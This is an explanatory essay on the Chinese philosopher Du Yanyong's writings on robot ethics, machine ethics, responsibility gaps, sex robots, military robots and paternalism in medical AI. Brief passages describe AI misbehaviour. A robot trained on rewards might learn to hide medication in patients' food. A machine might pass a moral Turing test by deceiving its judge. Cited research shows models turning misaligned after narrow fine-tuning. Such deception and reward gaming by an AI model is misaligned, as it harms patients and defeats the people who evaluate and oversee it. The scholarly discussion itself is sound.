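# Du Yanyong on robot ethics, AI safety and Chinese philosophy

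## Who Du Yanyong is and what Du has written

Du Yanyong (杜严勇, born 1976) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of technology at Tongji University in Shanghai. Since the mid-2010s Du has written about robots and artificial intelligence, mostly in Chinese and mostly in journal articles. Throughout this work, Du asks whether engineers should build moral judgement into machines, which people should answer for the harm a machine does, and what limits and institutions could keep AI's risks under control.

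### The basic terms

Du's writings deal with both robot ethics and machine ethics. Robot ethics is the study of the moral questions that arise when people make and use robots, such as whether a company may sell a robot that passes for a lover. Machine ethics is the study of how machines themselves could make moral judgements and act on them. Its central notion is the artificial moral agent, a machine built to take moral considerations into account when it acts. By this definition, the machine needs no feelings or free will. A modest example is a care robot that keeps a patient's diagnosis from a visitor because its designers made privacy a factor in its decisions.

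Chinese usage blurs this a little. Hou Naizhen (侯乃禎, 2022), in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese-language survey of Chinese work from July 2017 to January 2021, notes that Chinese writers translate "moral agent" as either 道德行为者 (moral actor) or 道德主体 (moral subject). The second phrase almost by itself brings consciousness into the discussion. Liu Yong'an, who uses it in the title of a 2021 article, argues that present-day AI lacks felt, first-person experience and so is not yet a moral subject. That argument is compatible with calling a machine a moral agent if the term means only that the machine takes moral considerations into account.

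Value alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct match human values. It overlaps with machine ethics but is not the same, since a system could behave acceptably without any moral reasoning of its own, because its training or restrictions leave it little choice. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University, told the magazine 新民周刊 (2025) that designers should align a humanoid robot's basic ethical settings rigidly but leave it some room for unsupervised learning. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, whose 2018 article Hou summarises, describes it as a system able to invent language and to reflect on itself as a whole, and regards it as a fatal danger because humans would lose their place in the world. Du adds the term ethical design (伦理设计), which means giving a robot some capacity for moral judgement and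 conduct.

### Posts and funding

In 2017 Du was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to the address on *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* (Du 2017), an article on moral responsibility that acknowledges a grant for research on the ethical problems of robots. The author page of the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, a Beijing journal of the philosophy and history of science, places Du in the university's School of Marxism, and still shows that affiliation beside an article from 2026. But Du had moved to Tongji University by June 2022, when *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence* (Du 2022) gave the School of Humanities there as the author's address. *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (Yang and Du 2025), written with Yang Jin, a doctoral student at Tongji, has the fullest note on Du's position. It gives Du's rank as distinguished professor (特聘教授), the research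 field as the ethics of science and technology, and the place of origin as Nanchong in Sichuan.

The same article acknowledges the National Social Science Fund, a major state funder of Chinese scholarship in the humanities and social sciences, for the "major project" 人工智能伦理风险防范研究 (research on preventing the ethical risks of AI), number 20&ZD041. The project supported Du's work, but it is unclear whether Du leads it. *2020年科研成果* (2021), a list of a year's research at Southeast University (东南大学) in Nanjing, lists Yue Jin (岳瑨) as the holder of a major project with exactly the same title. The philosopher Tian Haiping, in *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents* (2025), thanks the fund for a project with that title but with the number 20ZDA040. The two numbers suggest that the fund made two parallel awards under one title, in which case Yue could hold one and Du the other. This is only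 a reasonable guess, because none of these acknowledgements names the head of 20&ZD041.

### The writings, 2015 to 2026

The earliest work by Du with a known date is from 2015. Xie Hongming, Chen Liang and Yang Yingnan (2019) cite it in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突*, alongside a 2014 work by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, in discussing AI's effects on individual rights, regulation and global governance. Descriptions of Du's career also mention papers on military robots from about this time, but their titles and dates remain unconfirmed. Machine ethics first appears in Du's known work in 2016, with 机器伦理刍议 (roughly, "some remarks on machine ethics"), a six-page article in that year's first issue of the journal 科学技术哲学研究.

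Later in 2016, Du published 人工智能安全问题及其解决进路 ("The problem of AI safety and approaches to solving it"). It is a journal article, though people sometimes describe it as a book. Hou's reference list places it in the philosophy journal 哲学动态, 2016, issue 9, pages 99 to 104, and marks it with a J, which Chinese bibliographies use for journal articles (monographs get an M). The article proposes ethical design, limits on where AI may operate and a ceiling on how intelligent it may become, but its six pages left little room to work out how a government would enforce any of them.

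According to the abstract of the 2017 article on responsibility, people and organisations should answer for a robot's conduct, never the robot alone. The journal received the manuscript on 14 March 2017, almost four months before the Chinese government published its national AI plan, so Du took up the subject before the policies that later drew many Chinese philosophers to it. In 2021 Du and Wu Hong published an article on how AI ethics might move from principles to action. Yang and Du later cite it for the observation that the many competing lists of AI principles converge.

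Two articles from 2022 show how the strands fit together, though this account relies on their abstracts. The first, published in April in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature with an English abstract, is about sex robots. Du reports that some people in surveys from many countries say they would have sex with a robot, though the share is not high. Du then reviews the ethical disputes: whether such machines turn women into objects, what consent and rape could mean with a machine, whether users deceive themselves or withdraw from other people, and whether opponents should campaign against the whole product. The abstract does not call for a ban. Du recommends building sex robots as artificial moral agents, drawing a bottom line for their development and use, and setting up better norms and a full system of risk prevention. The proposal therefore combines machine ethics with external control. Du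 also wants future research to start from "positive" sexuality, psychology and technology, which suggests an interest in how the machines might improve people's well-being as well as in the harm.

The second article came out in English that June in *Frontiers of Philosophy in China* and reads broadly like a work plan for the project on AI's ethical risks. In the abstract, Du describes research on preventing such risks as still at an early stage and gives it several tasks, including broadening its theoretical foundation, evaluating risks and achieving ethical design. The stated goals include providing "ethical support" for the development of AI technology. Du thus treats ethics as a way to help the technology develop safely, and does not oppose AI as such.

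By 2025 Du had moved from robots to the companies and public bodies that make promises about AI. Yang and Du wrote about ethics washing (伦理漂洗), misleading claims that make a product or organisation look more ethical than it is. The most recent article, by Lv Yujing and Du (June 2026), is about paternalism in medical AI, where systems in effect decide for people for their own good. According to its abstract, this paternalism restricts doctors as well as patients, and can make medical decisions less reliable and less fair. Lv and Du want patients to take a real part in decisions, but they also defend a moderate form of the doctor's authority, because someone has to make up for the machine's limits. This continues an idea from the 2017 article, that a person should remain able to judge and take responsibility however capable the system is.

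Two books are also attributed to Du, a monograph on robot ethics and 人工智能伦理引论 (*Introduction to AI Ethics*), but their publishers, years and contents are unconfirmed. An account of Du's position therefore has to rely on the articles, and it is best supported where the full text is available, as with the 2025 article on ethics washing.

### AI ethics in China after 2017

When Du began, the field in China was small. It grew quickly after July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. Hou counts about fifteen uses of the word "ethics" in the plan, and the State Council treated ethical norms as one of the safeguards for its AI strategy. In May 2019 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up an ethics committee, and in June a national expert committee published eight governance principles, including fairness, privacy and shared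 responsibility. Companies issued principles too, and Wu Wenjun, Huang Tiejun and Gong Ke (2020), in *中国人工智能的伦理原则及其治理技术发展*, surveyed those of government, research bodies and firms. Binding procedures came more slowly. Ten government departments issued trial measures for the ethics review of science and technology in 2023. By October 2025 there were measures specific to AI, which 新民晚报's *人工智能时代的科技伦理* (2025) describes. Under them, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies carry the main responsibility for ethics and should form an AI ethics committee if they have the means. Lu Yi and Cui Zhongliang (2022), in *Research progress and trend on the artificial intelligence ethics in China*, complained that the research cut theory off from practice, lacked system and followed stale lines. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, found 151 articles on AI ethics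 in the main Chinese academic database for the first half of 2025 alone. Superintelligence, which Du was discussing in 2016, is now a subject of official conferences, and Yang Qingfeng, Chen Danni and colleagues (2026) prepared a Fudan University report on it, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, for a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026.

### Two senses of a "Chinese philosophical approach"

Calling all of this a Chinese philosophical approach to AI is ambiguous. The phrase can mean philosophy that people write in China, for Chinese journals and with Chinese policy in view, whatever books they argue from. It can also mean philosophy that argues from Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas, wherever the author lives.

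Dai Yibin works in China, at Shanghai University, but draws on a French philosopher. Dai asks whether a robot could be a being to whom people owe moral consideration, and bases the answer on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that the face of another person makes a moral demand on us. JeeLoo Liu teaches in the United States, at California State University, Fullerton, and draws on Chinese philosophy. Liu's *Confucian Robotic Ethics* (2023) derives moral rules for robots from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius.

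In 2018, participants in a debating event at the Confucius Academy (孔学堂) discussed whether the old Confucian distinction between humans and beasts also applies to robots. Several of the resulting papers used the distinction to defend human dignity against machines. Other Confucian scholars start from the doctrine that all things form one body (万物一体) and reach very different conclusions. Peng Guoxiang argues from it that humans should stop regarding AI as a mere tool under their control, and that a conscious AI with feelings might turn out to be a friend. An ancient premise like this can shape an argument's conclusion, and Peng's is hard to reconcile with Du's 2016 proposal to limit the intelligence of machines.

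Vocabulary alone is weaker evidence. The national ethical norms of 2021 call for "human–computer harmony and friendliness", which Di Toro reads as Confucian. That may be right, but harmony has also been a Chinese government slogan since Hu Jintao's presidency, as Di Toro mentions in a note, and an official can use the word without thinking of any argument from the classics. Di Toro also observes that Chinese essays on AI ethics refer to Western philosophy very often, while European and North American authors show little interest in Chinese thought.

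Du is plainly a Chinese philosopher in the first sense, but there is little evidence so far about the second. Hou covers Confucian work on AI in separate sections and discusses Du elsewhere, alongside Zhao Tingyang and others who write about the dangers of future AI. The article on ethics washing starts from a definition by the Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi. Of the 29 works in its reference list, 27 are in English or German, and the other two are recent Chinese articles, one of which Du wrote with Wu Hong. The list includes no Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist texts.

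## Building moral judgement into robots

Du's main discussion of ethical design is 机器人伦理设计进路及其评价 ("Approaches to the ethical design of robots and their evaluation"), an article apparently from 2017. Du argues that robots need some capacity to judge and act morally because they are becoming more capable and more involved in people's daily lives. Du acknowledges that some scholars oppose artificial moral agents, then sorts the ways of building them into four theoretical approaches (top-down rules, bottom-up learning, a hybrid of the two, and a relational approach) and three practical ones (from computer science, cognitive science and value sensitive design).

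Some machines already carry out moral choices. Liu points out that engineers can program a military drone to hold its fire when it detects civilians near a target, and a health-care robot to start life-saving measures or forgo them. Somebody has made a moral decision in both cases, whether or not the machine counts as a moral agent. Opponents can reply that such machines, like lifts, only need to be safe, but a care robot could be physically harmless and still humiliate a patient or betray a confidence, so its designers need some further standard. They can also object that talk of moral machines gives manufacturers an excuse when something goes wrong. That objection hardly applies to Du, who argued in 2017 that people and organisations must answer for what a robot does.

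### Rules, learning and relationships

Suppose a robot in a nursing home brings a patient a pill for high blood pressure, and the patient refuses it. The robot could ask again, explain the risk, come back later, call a nurse or accept the refusal. Persisting may protect the patient's health, but a competent adult also has a right to refuse.

In a top-down design, engineers write general moral rules into the machine, which then deduces what to do in each situation. The best-known such rules are Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 science-fiction story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. These laws work badly for the care robot. Missing the tablet may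 harm the patient, so the First Law overrides the order to go away. If persuasion fails, the robot cannot use force, because that might injure the patient, and it cannot leave, because that would be harmful inaction. The patient's refusal counts only as an order, which the robot may have to disregard.

Asimov based plots on such conflicts. Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (2017) retells the first of them, in which a robot on Mercury is ordered to collect selenium from a place where a toxic gas threatens to destroy it. The robot retreats to save itself, turns back to obey, and ends up circling. Liu describes similar behaviour in laboratory experiments by Alan Winfield and colleagues, who gave a robot the task of stopping other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. The robot succeeded when one "person" was in danger, but when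 two were, it dithered in almost half of the trials and saved neither.

Asimov later added a law protecting humanity as a whole, which takes priority over the other three. Liu objects that people have used the abstract idea of "humanity" to justify eugenics and ethnic cleansing, so a robot with this law might do terrible things to individuals. The laws do reflect something people want from robots, though. In three experiments, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted robots more when the robots followed the laws, and that obedience to human commands also raised trust. But these findings don't help an engineer decide what a robot should do when its rules conflict.

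A better rule-writer could add a rule about refusing treatment. The robot would then have to recognise whether the patient is competent, frightened or merely annoyed, and each of these would need further rules. In *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能*, Wang Liang argues that top-down algorithms based on duties or utility fail because real situations are too complex. Wang prefers a bottom-up design, in which the machine learns from its surroundings without engineers fixing a theory beforehand. Wang's model is virtue ethics, in which people become good by imitating good people and gaining experience, and Wang thinks this fits some methods of machine learning well.

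A bottom-up care robot would handle many refusals and get feedback on its responses. It might learn to wait when a patient is irritable and to fetch a nurse when a patient seems confused. What it learns depends heavily on the feedback. If the designers reward it for every tablet a patient swallows, it may learn to nag patients or hide tablets in their food. Liu also reports that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach doubted in 2005 whether such learning could prepare a machine for the more complex dilemmas of daily life.

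The hybrid approach combines general principles with learning. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson have built systems of roughly this kind. Nemura (2023) explains in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* that their system reasons by rules but does not receive all of them in advance. Experts judge particular cases, and the machine infers the rule behind their judgements. For the tablet, the designers might start from three duties: to help the patient, to prevent harm and to respect the patient's choice. The machine could then infer from the experts' judgements that it should accept a refusal unless the danger is serious or the patient does not understand it, and that it should call a nurse in those cases. Liu quotes the Andersons' argument that a machine with principles can find the right action in a new situation and justify it. The hybrid approach looks like the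 best of the three for this case, though it inherits any blind spots the experts share.

A relational approach starts from the bond between the person and the robot. In the version proposed in *Confucian Robot Ethics* (Zhu, Williams and Wen, 2019), designers ask what social role the robot will have, which traits would make it good in that role, and what kind of person its user is becoming through daily contact. A robot that has looked after the patient for two years might then be entitled to remonstrate, as a friend would, while one that only delivers medicines should report the refusal and move on. The paper discusses a similar point about a feature of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa that rewards politeness. A child may learn something different when a father refuses to answer a rude request than when a stranger does. The danger is that a company can also design the relationship to exploit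 the patient's trust.

Du's three practical approaches concern engineers' methods. In the first, computer scientists turn moral principles into logic and algorithms. In the second, cognitive scientists model how people perceive, feel and decide, hoping that a machine with a similar process will reach similar judgements. In the third, value sensitive design, designers find out whom a product will affect and what those people care about, then adapt the product accordingly. They would interview patients, families and nurses before setting how often the robot may repeat its reminder. Luo Ao and Li Tao still recommend this method for AI in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*. It also featured in a group of articles on ethical governance that Du planned for the Journal of Dialectics of Nature in January 2025. According to the editor's note, Zhang Xueyi, Zhou Zhou and colleagues used it to survey the public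 and rank the values people were most sensitive to. Such a ranking is useful but cannot show that the majority is right.

This discussion is now partly historical, because developers of language models rarely write moral rules as code. Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue (2026), in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm Facing the Dilemma of Reverse Value Alignment*, name adversarial testing and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the key alignment techniques for OpenAI's GPT-4. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely. They report that the developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 relied on reinforcement learning alone. In the older vocabulary, these methods are mostly bottom-up. Some developers also write principles in ordinary language and use them in training, which is closer to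 a hybrid approach. Liao, in *The Philosophical Foundations, Basic Characteristics and Methods of Machine Ethics*, accordingly describes machine ethics as a way to give AI systems a capability for "ethical alignment".

### Testing a moral machine

Engineers need a way to tell whether they have succeeded in building such a machine, and one proposal is the moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot pick it out. *Issues in robot ethics* (Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, 2015) examines robot ethics through this test, and *Моральный тест Тьюринга* (Antipov, 2025) considers how to adapt it to AI decisions in bioethics.

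Du prefers verification, which means checking that the machine's design and reasoning reliably lead to acceptable conduct. Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued for this in 2016. They objected that the moral Turing test relies on imitation, so a machine could pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly in a humanlike way. For example, a care robot might talk movingly about a patient's dignity and still hide medication in the patient's food. Humans are also a poor standard in some respects. A robot that never lost its patience might fail the test because the judge would realise it wasn't human.

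Later evidence gives more reason to distrust good answers. Sun and Wang cite research from February 2025 by Truthful AI, University College London and others, who took language models that seemed well aligned and trained them further on a narrow coding task. The models then behaved badly on a wide range of other subjects. Talking to them before that training would have given no warning. But verification is much harder for these models than for the robots Du had in mind. Engineers can read a rule-based robot's rules and check that no combination of them permits hiding a tablet. A large neural network has no such list, so its developers depend on behavioural tests and a partial understanding of what happens inside it. Du's preference is sound as a goal, but it suits top-down and hybrid designs better than the learned systems that have since overtaken them.

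### Sex robots as an applied case

Du applies ethical design most clearly to sex robots. *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections* (Du, 2022) recommends building the robots as artificial moral agents, the only one of its remedies that changes the machine's own judgement. This proposal could achieve much more in some of the disputes Du reviews than in others.

Building moral judgement into robots is most promising for consent. A robot with some moral judgement could refuse violent or degrading treatment, which might discourage users from rehearsing it. But the manufacturer would have designed the refusal, and another manufacturer could sell a robot whose refusals are meant for the user to overcome. This is a reason for Du's bottom line, since moral reasoning in one company's product does not constrain a competitor.

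The dispute over objectification is about what users learn about women from companion robots, and the way the robots behave may make things worse. The Confucian scholar Fang Xudong has defended companion robots on the ground that they can embody the traditional "wifely virtues" of gentleness, obedience and loyalty. Fang argues that a robot's obedience oppresses nobody because the robot is a thing. Qiu and Cheng (2025), in *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots*, reply that this mistakes a male wish for a universal ideal of marriage. They cite a Chinese survey in which 35.3% of women aged 18 to 29, and 33.3% of men, preferred companion robots for emotional bonds without sex. The gap between the sexes is tiny, but the figures suggest that many women want something other than a servant. Qiu and Cheng add that early Confucian texts made respect central to marriage, and that the doctrine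 of a husband's authority over his wife came only with the Han dynasty.

Qiu and Cheng argue that users of companion robots deceive themselves. To feel loved, users have to treat the robot as someone who can respond, but to avoid any moral responsibility towards it they have to remember that it is property. Ethical design could make this worse, because a robot that seems to weigh right and wrong is more convincing as a person. A designer could make the robot regularly remind users that it is a machine, though this would reduce sales. Qiu and Cheng concede that companion robots might relieve the symptoms of isolation, but deny that they can replace family life. A robot could encourage its owner to see friends, but helping owners who have no friends is a matter for Du's wider system of prevention.

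Other Confucian writers are less hostile to sex robots themselves. Xu Hanhui's *Sexual tools rather than perfect partners* (2024) discusses Fan Ruiping's view that sex robots cannot be perfect partners and that people should not regard them as such. Xu asks what Confucians should say if a future robot offers sex, emotional support and housework together, how anyone could prevent addictive use, and whether a couple may acceptably use a robot as a mere tool. A blanket ban is hardest to justify for couples, because the robot then does not replace anyone.

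### Whose values go in

The argument so far rests on the assumption that everyone agrees on what good moral judgement is. An editor's note to a group of articles on algorithm design in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature calls the idea of a moral algorithm attractive but warns of tensions among human moral principles. The philosophers JeeLoo Liu and Xia Yonghong respond to this difficulty very differently.

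Liu proposes a Confucian approach. As Hou notes, Liu first presented the paper in English in 2017, so it dates from around the same time as Du's survey of design approaches. Liu first rejects two Western alternatives. One is Immanuel Kant's rule, under which a robot should treat humanity never merely as a means but always also as an end. Liu finds it odd to build a moral agent for our own use and make it follow this rule, since we would be treating that agent as a means. The other is a utilitarian rule, under which a self-driving car might sacrifice its passengers to save more people. Few people would buy such a car, and Liu adds that a robot would lack the human reluctance to sacrifice individuals for the total good.

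Liu proposes three rules instead, each from a virtue in the *Analects*. The first, from loyalty (忠), is that a robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role. The second, from reciprocity (恕), is that it should not impose on people what they would most dislike, if it has other options. The third, from humaneness (仁), is that it must help people improve morally, so far as the first two rules allow, and must refuse to help with immoral projects. Liu tests these rules on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A Confucian robot diverts the trolley only if it is the driver or has charge of the line, and it never pushes a bystander off a bridge to stop the trolley. Liu values this restraint and thinks people would rather have a robot hold back when action and inaction would both hurt someone.

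Fang Xudong, who defended companion robots, objects that a robot which puts its role first may become morally indifferent. The Confucian classic *Mencius* says that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. Liu's robot might walk past if rescuing children is not its job. Wu Tongli objects more generally that the three virtues guide people in particular situations within a community, and that they lose their meaning when Liu turns them into rules. The nursing home example shows a further problem. A robot whose role is to remind patients to take their medicine should stop after the reminder, but one whose role is to make sure they take it should persist. Under the first rule, the moral decision is therefore made by whoever writes the job description, usually the manufacturer or the nursing home.

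Xia Yonghong (2025) argues in *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that seeking one right set of values is a mistake. People disagree even within one society, their values change, and a single standard may entrench the outlook of dominant groups, often white middle-class Western men. Xia also argues that present methods cannot technically achieve alignment, because a machine that lacks common sense will follow an instruction literally. In a thought experiment by Daniel Dennett, three robots in turn try to fetch a battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first wheels out the trolley that holds both the battery and the bomb. The second is still deducing the consequences of moving the trolley when the bomb explodes, and the third is still sorting the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones.

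Xia's remedy is to give AI a vulnerable body, so that some things matter to it and it can tell what is relevant. Xia notes that nurses show patience and sympathy partly through touch and movement, and that it is hard to imagine teaching this to a machine without a body. But an AI with needs of its own would also form its own values, which might be hostile to people. Xia therefore proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生), based on the principles of mutual benefit and mutual recognition. Under mutual benefit, humans and machines would depend on each other and compete as little as possible. For example, machines might prefer to live in deserts, and would rely on people for electricity. Under mutual recognition, each side would accept that the other has value in itself, and designers would give machines enough fellow feeling to share a world with people.

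The technical half of Xia's case has weakened quickly. Language models now infer much of what people leave unsaid without having vulnerable bodies, so it is much less clear that such bodies are needed. The proposal also has a deeper problem. Xia says that humans must not let a superintelligence master the production of every resource or become more general in its abilities than they are, but enforcing those limits would take the control that Xia expects people to lose. Xia concedes that symbiosis could bring new risks, including the decline and obsolescence of humans. Sun and Wang are sympathetic to symbiosis but still expect people to drift towards the machines' values under it, though they think the drift would be easier to see.

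Xia's article opened the group that Du planned in January 2025, and the editor's note calls value symbiosis a "novel approach". That description is polite and doesn't show that Du accepts the idea. The proposal fits poorly with Du's wish to limit AI's intelligence and range of use, where ethical design is one of several safety measures. Its name suggests harmony, but its sources are not especially Chinese. Xia argues mainly from Hubert Dreyfus, Axel Honneth, Charles Taylor and the phenomenologists, and mentions Zhao Tingyang in a footnote.

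There is no evidence that Du's case for ethical design rests on classical Chinese thought. The contrast between top-down and bottom-up design comes from Wallach, Allen and their colleagues, and value sensitive design comes from the United States. On sex robots, Qiu and Cheng draw on the *Book of Changes* and the *Book of Rites* to argue about marriage and the continuation of the family, but the abstract of Du's paper on the subject mentions no Confucian ideas.

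## Who answers for a robot's harm, and whether robots have rights

A robot will sometimes do harm, however well engineers build moral judgement into it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine does harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. He had learning machines in mind. People normally blame someone only for what that person could have foreseen and controlled. If a robot's behaviour keeps changing as it gains experience, its designers may be unable to predict it, and its users know even less. Blaming the robot doesn't help much either, since it cannot feel guilt or suffer punishment.

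### Du's division of responsibility

In the abstract of the 2017 article, Du denies that robots become responsible in their own right as they grow more autonomous and better at learning. Du divides the responsibility among designers, manufacturers, users, government bodies and other organisations, and wants specific mechanisms to make each of them carry its share. Without these mechanisms, Du expects "organised irresponsibility", the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's term for a situation in which so many bodies contribute to a danger that each can plausibly blame another.

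The computer scientist Thomas Hellström takes nearly the opposite view in *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, arguing that a robot's "autonomous power", and especially its ability to learn, is decisive for whether to assign it moral responsibility. Hellström also expects that people will one day blame robots for what they do. They may well do so, but their blame could be misplaced. Du's position is stronger, at least for robots like today's, because the ability to learn isn't enough to shift responsibility to the robot, just as a dog's owner is still responsible for its bite even though the dog can learn.

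Suppose a driverless car's software mistakes a cyclist's reflective cape for a road sign on a wet night, the car does not brake, and the cyclist dies. An investigator could use Du's list to decide where to look. The designers may never have tested the software on reflective clothing in the rain. The manufacturer may have left out a sensor to save money, or ignored earlier reports of the same mistake. The owner may have sent the car out in weather that the manual excluded, or the licensing authority may never have asked for a wet-weather test. Several of these could be true at once, and the list alone does not settle how much each party owes. A working mechanism for assigning responsibility would need at least a recorder in the car and an investigator with access to the company's files.

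Without such a mechanism, the parties can easily avoid responsibility. Luo and Li give the example of Tesla's driver-assistance system. In several crash investigations, Tesla has stressed that the system is only "Level 2", which means that the driver must supervise it throughout. But the name "Autopilot" suggests a more capable system, and drivers who use such systems for a long time become less alert. Tesla can therefore blame the driver, who can in turn blame the product. This example of organised irresponsibility involves only two parties, while Du lists five.

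Most of the legal scholars whom Du surveys on driverless cars would hold manufacturers, sellers and users liable, and would not treat the car as a responsible party of any kind. Du takes this as evidence that it is reasonable to divide moral responsibility among people. The support is only partial, because the scholars' list includes sellers but leaves out designers and government bodies, and so does not confirm Du's own division. Legal liability also differs from moral responsibility. A court can order a manufacturer to compensate the cyclist's family for a defect even if no engineer was careless. The legal consensus is good evidence that the law can manage without holding the car responsible, but weaker evidence about who deserves blame.

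### When nobody could foresee the harm

The hardest case for Du's reply is a crash in which everybody did their job. The designers tested the software in the rain, the manufacturer fixed every reported fault, the owner followed the manual and the authority set demanding tests. The mistake came from a combination of cape, rain and headlights that nobody had thought of. Du can still name five kinds of responsible party, but none of them seems to have done anything wrong. The fact that the robot isn't responsible doesn't mean that somebody else is.

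Compensating a robot's victims is the easier part of the problem. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), the legal theorist Feng Jie sets out several ways to do it. The owner, manufacturer or user could pay, depending on whether the harm came from a design flaw or misuse. They could instead set up a compensation fund that caps what they owe, and Feng thinks society might tolerate the cap to encourage the industry. The law could also require insurance, as it does for cars, with a fund to cover whatever the insurance does not. People pay under all of these arrangements, and Feng concludes that people always answer for robots in law. But an insurer can compensate a victim's family without anyone having been at fault, and the family may want someone to admit wrongdoing.

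Du could reply that the company knew its software would sometimes fail in unpredictable ways and sold the car anyway, so it could foresee this kind of harm, if not this particular crash. This reply is convincing when the company skipped reasonable precautions, such as a limited trial or a way to correct the software quickly. If the company took every reasonable precaution, and its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do, blaming it seems unfair. It would still have to explain the crash, compensate the family and change the software in its other cars. Dividing responsibility therefore settles who must pay and who must act, but it can still leave nobody who deserves blame. That may be acceptable, since human drivers also cause some deaths that are nobody's fault.

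Luo and Li would spread responsibility more widely. They hold that it "emerges" across a network of designers, users, technical systems and social surroundings, because AI changes what people notice and how they act. They are right that a car that dulls its driver's attention affects how the driver acts. But this is a reason to blame the driver less and the designers more, and it doesn't require holding the car partly responsible. A network in which nobody in particular is responsible is also close to what Du fears. The two views are fairly close in practice, since Luo and Li also want regular audits, users who report faults, and laws that fix each party's responsibilities.

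### Military robots

A death is harder to dismiss as an accident when a weapon caused it. Armed sentry robots were already on the border between the two Koreas in 2010. Du's early writing on military robots is hard to obtain, so the 2017 article is the best guide to how Du would divide responsibility for these robots.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the best-known argument that no such division can work. He asks who is responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, such as bombing soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose the wrong targets. The more autonomous the machine is, the less the commander's orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths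 in it, and concludes that armies should not use these weapons.

On Du's approach, the commander, the manufacturer and the state would all have to answer for the killings. A commander who sends out an unpredictable weapon risks other people's lives, much like one who fires inaccurate artillery near a village. That recklessness can justify punishment. But a soldier who deliberately killed the prisoners would be a murderer, and in Sparrow's case no human chose to kill them. Under Du's division of responsibility, people can be punished, but for a lesser wrong than the one the victims suffered.

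The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the main case in favour of such weapons. Soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge. A robot has no such emotions and need not shoot first to protect itself. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke the laws of war. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, also count the lack of emotions among the advantages of war robots, along with saving the lives of the soldiers they replace. Arkin could be right that robots would reduce wrongful deaths, and Sparrow could also be right that no one could answer for the deaths robots caused. An army would then have to choose between reducing atrocities and being able to hold someone responsible for them.

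In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) later concedes that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets is stronger than critics had admitted, at least in some restricted settings. Sparrow still objects that killing by machine fails to respect the enemy's humanity. Du's division of responsibility cannot resolve this objection, which would apply even if everyone knew whom to blame.

Chinese writers on the subject have mostly looked for ways to keep people involved. Wang Donghao's *The Moral Issues Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recommends joining humans and machines in a single cognitive system, partly because this makes it easier to settle who is responsible. *人工智能应用于军事的伦理问题* (2024), by He Jie, Sun Xiaoyu and colleagues, treats preventing a major catastrophe as the minimum requirement and calls for continued work on gaps in accountability and for international discussion.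 Wang's proposal would help Du's division most, provided the human has enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

### Paternalism in medical AI

In hospitals, the doctor already holds the position that Wang recommends. In the June 2026 article, Lv and Du examine how medical AI can come to make decisions with little or no participation by doctors and patients, which they describe as a move from "doctor knows best" to "machine knows best". This can happen without any hospital announcing it. A system ranks the treatments, the doctor tends to accept the top one because the software seems more capable, and the patient then faces the combined authority of both.

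Lv and Du accept that this kind of paternalism is sometimes justified, as long as people remain free to refuse the help. A system can help a doctor who faces an emergency or a rare disease, and it can guide a patient who is not well placed to decide. If patients cannot refuse it, their autonomy suffers. The system may recommend something that goes against their plans, they may not understand the recommendation, and growing dependence may weaken their own judgement. Doctors lose autonomy too. Some AI systems now read breast X-rays as well as radiologists or better, and Lv and Du worry that doctors who rely on them will let their own skills decline.

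Lv and Du acknowledge that software sometimes predicts an incapacitated patient's wishes more accurately than the person deciding on the patient's behalf. But they argue that satisfying a predicted preference is not the same as weighing benefits, risks and costs for a particular person. They also worry about bias, and cite a melanoma program from Heidelberg trained on more than 100,000 images of white people's skin. When a system like this treats some groups unfairly, it is hard to trace the injustice to any individual, and the machine cannot be held responsible. Lv and Du call this a gap in responsibility (责任空档). Du now recognises in medicine the problem that the 2017 article was meant to prevent.

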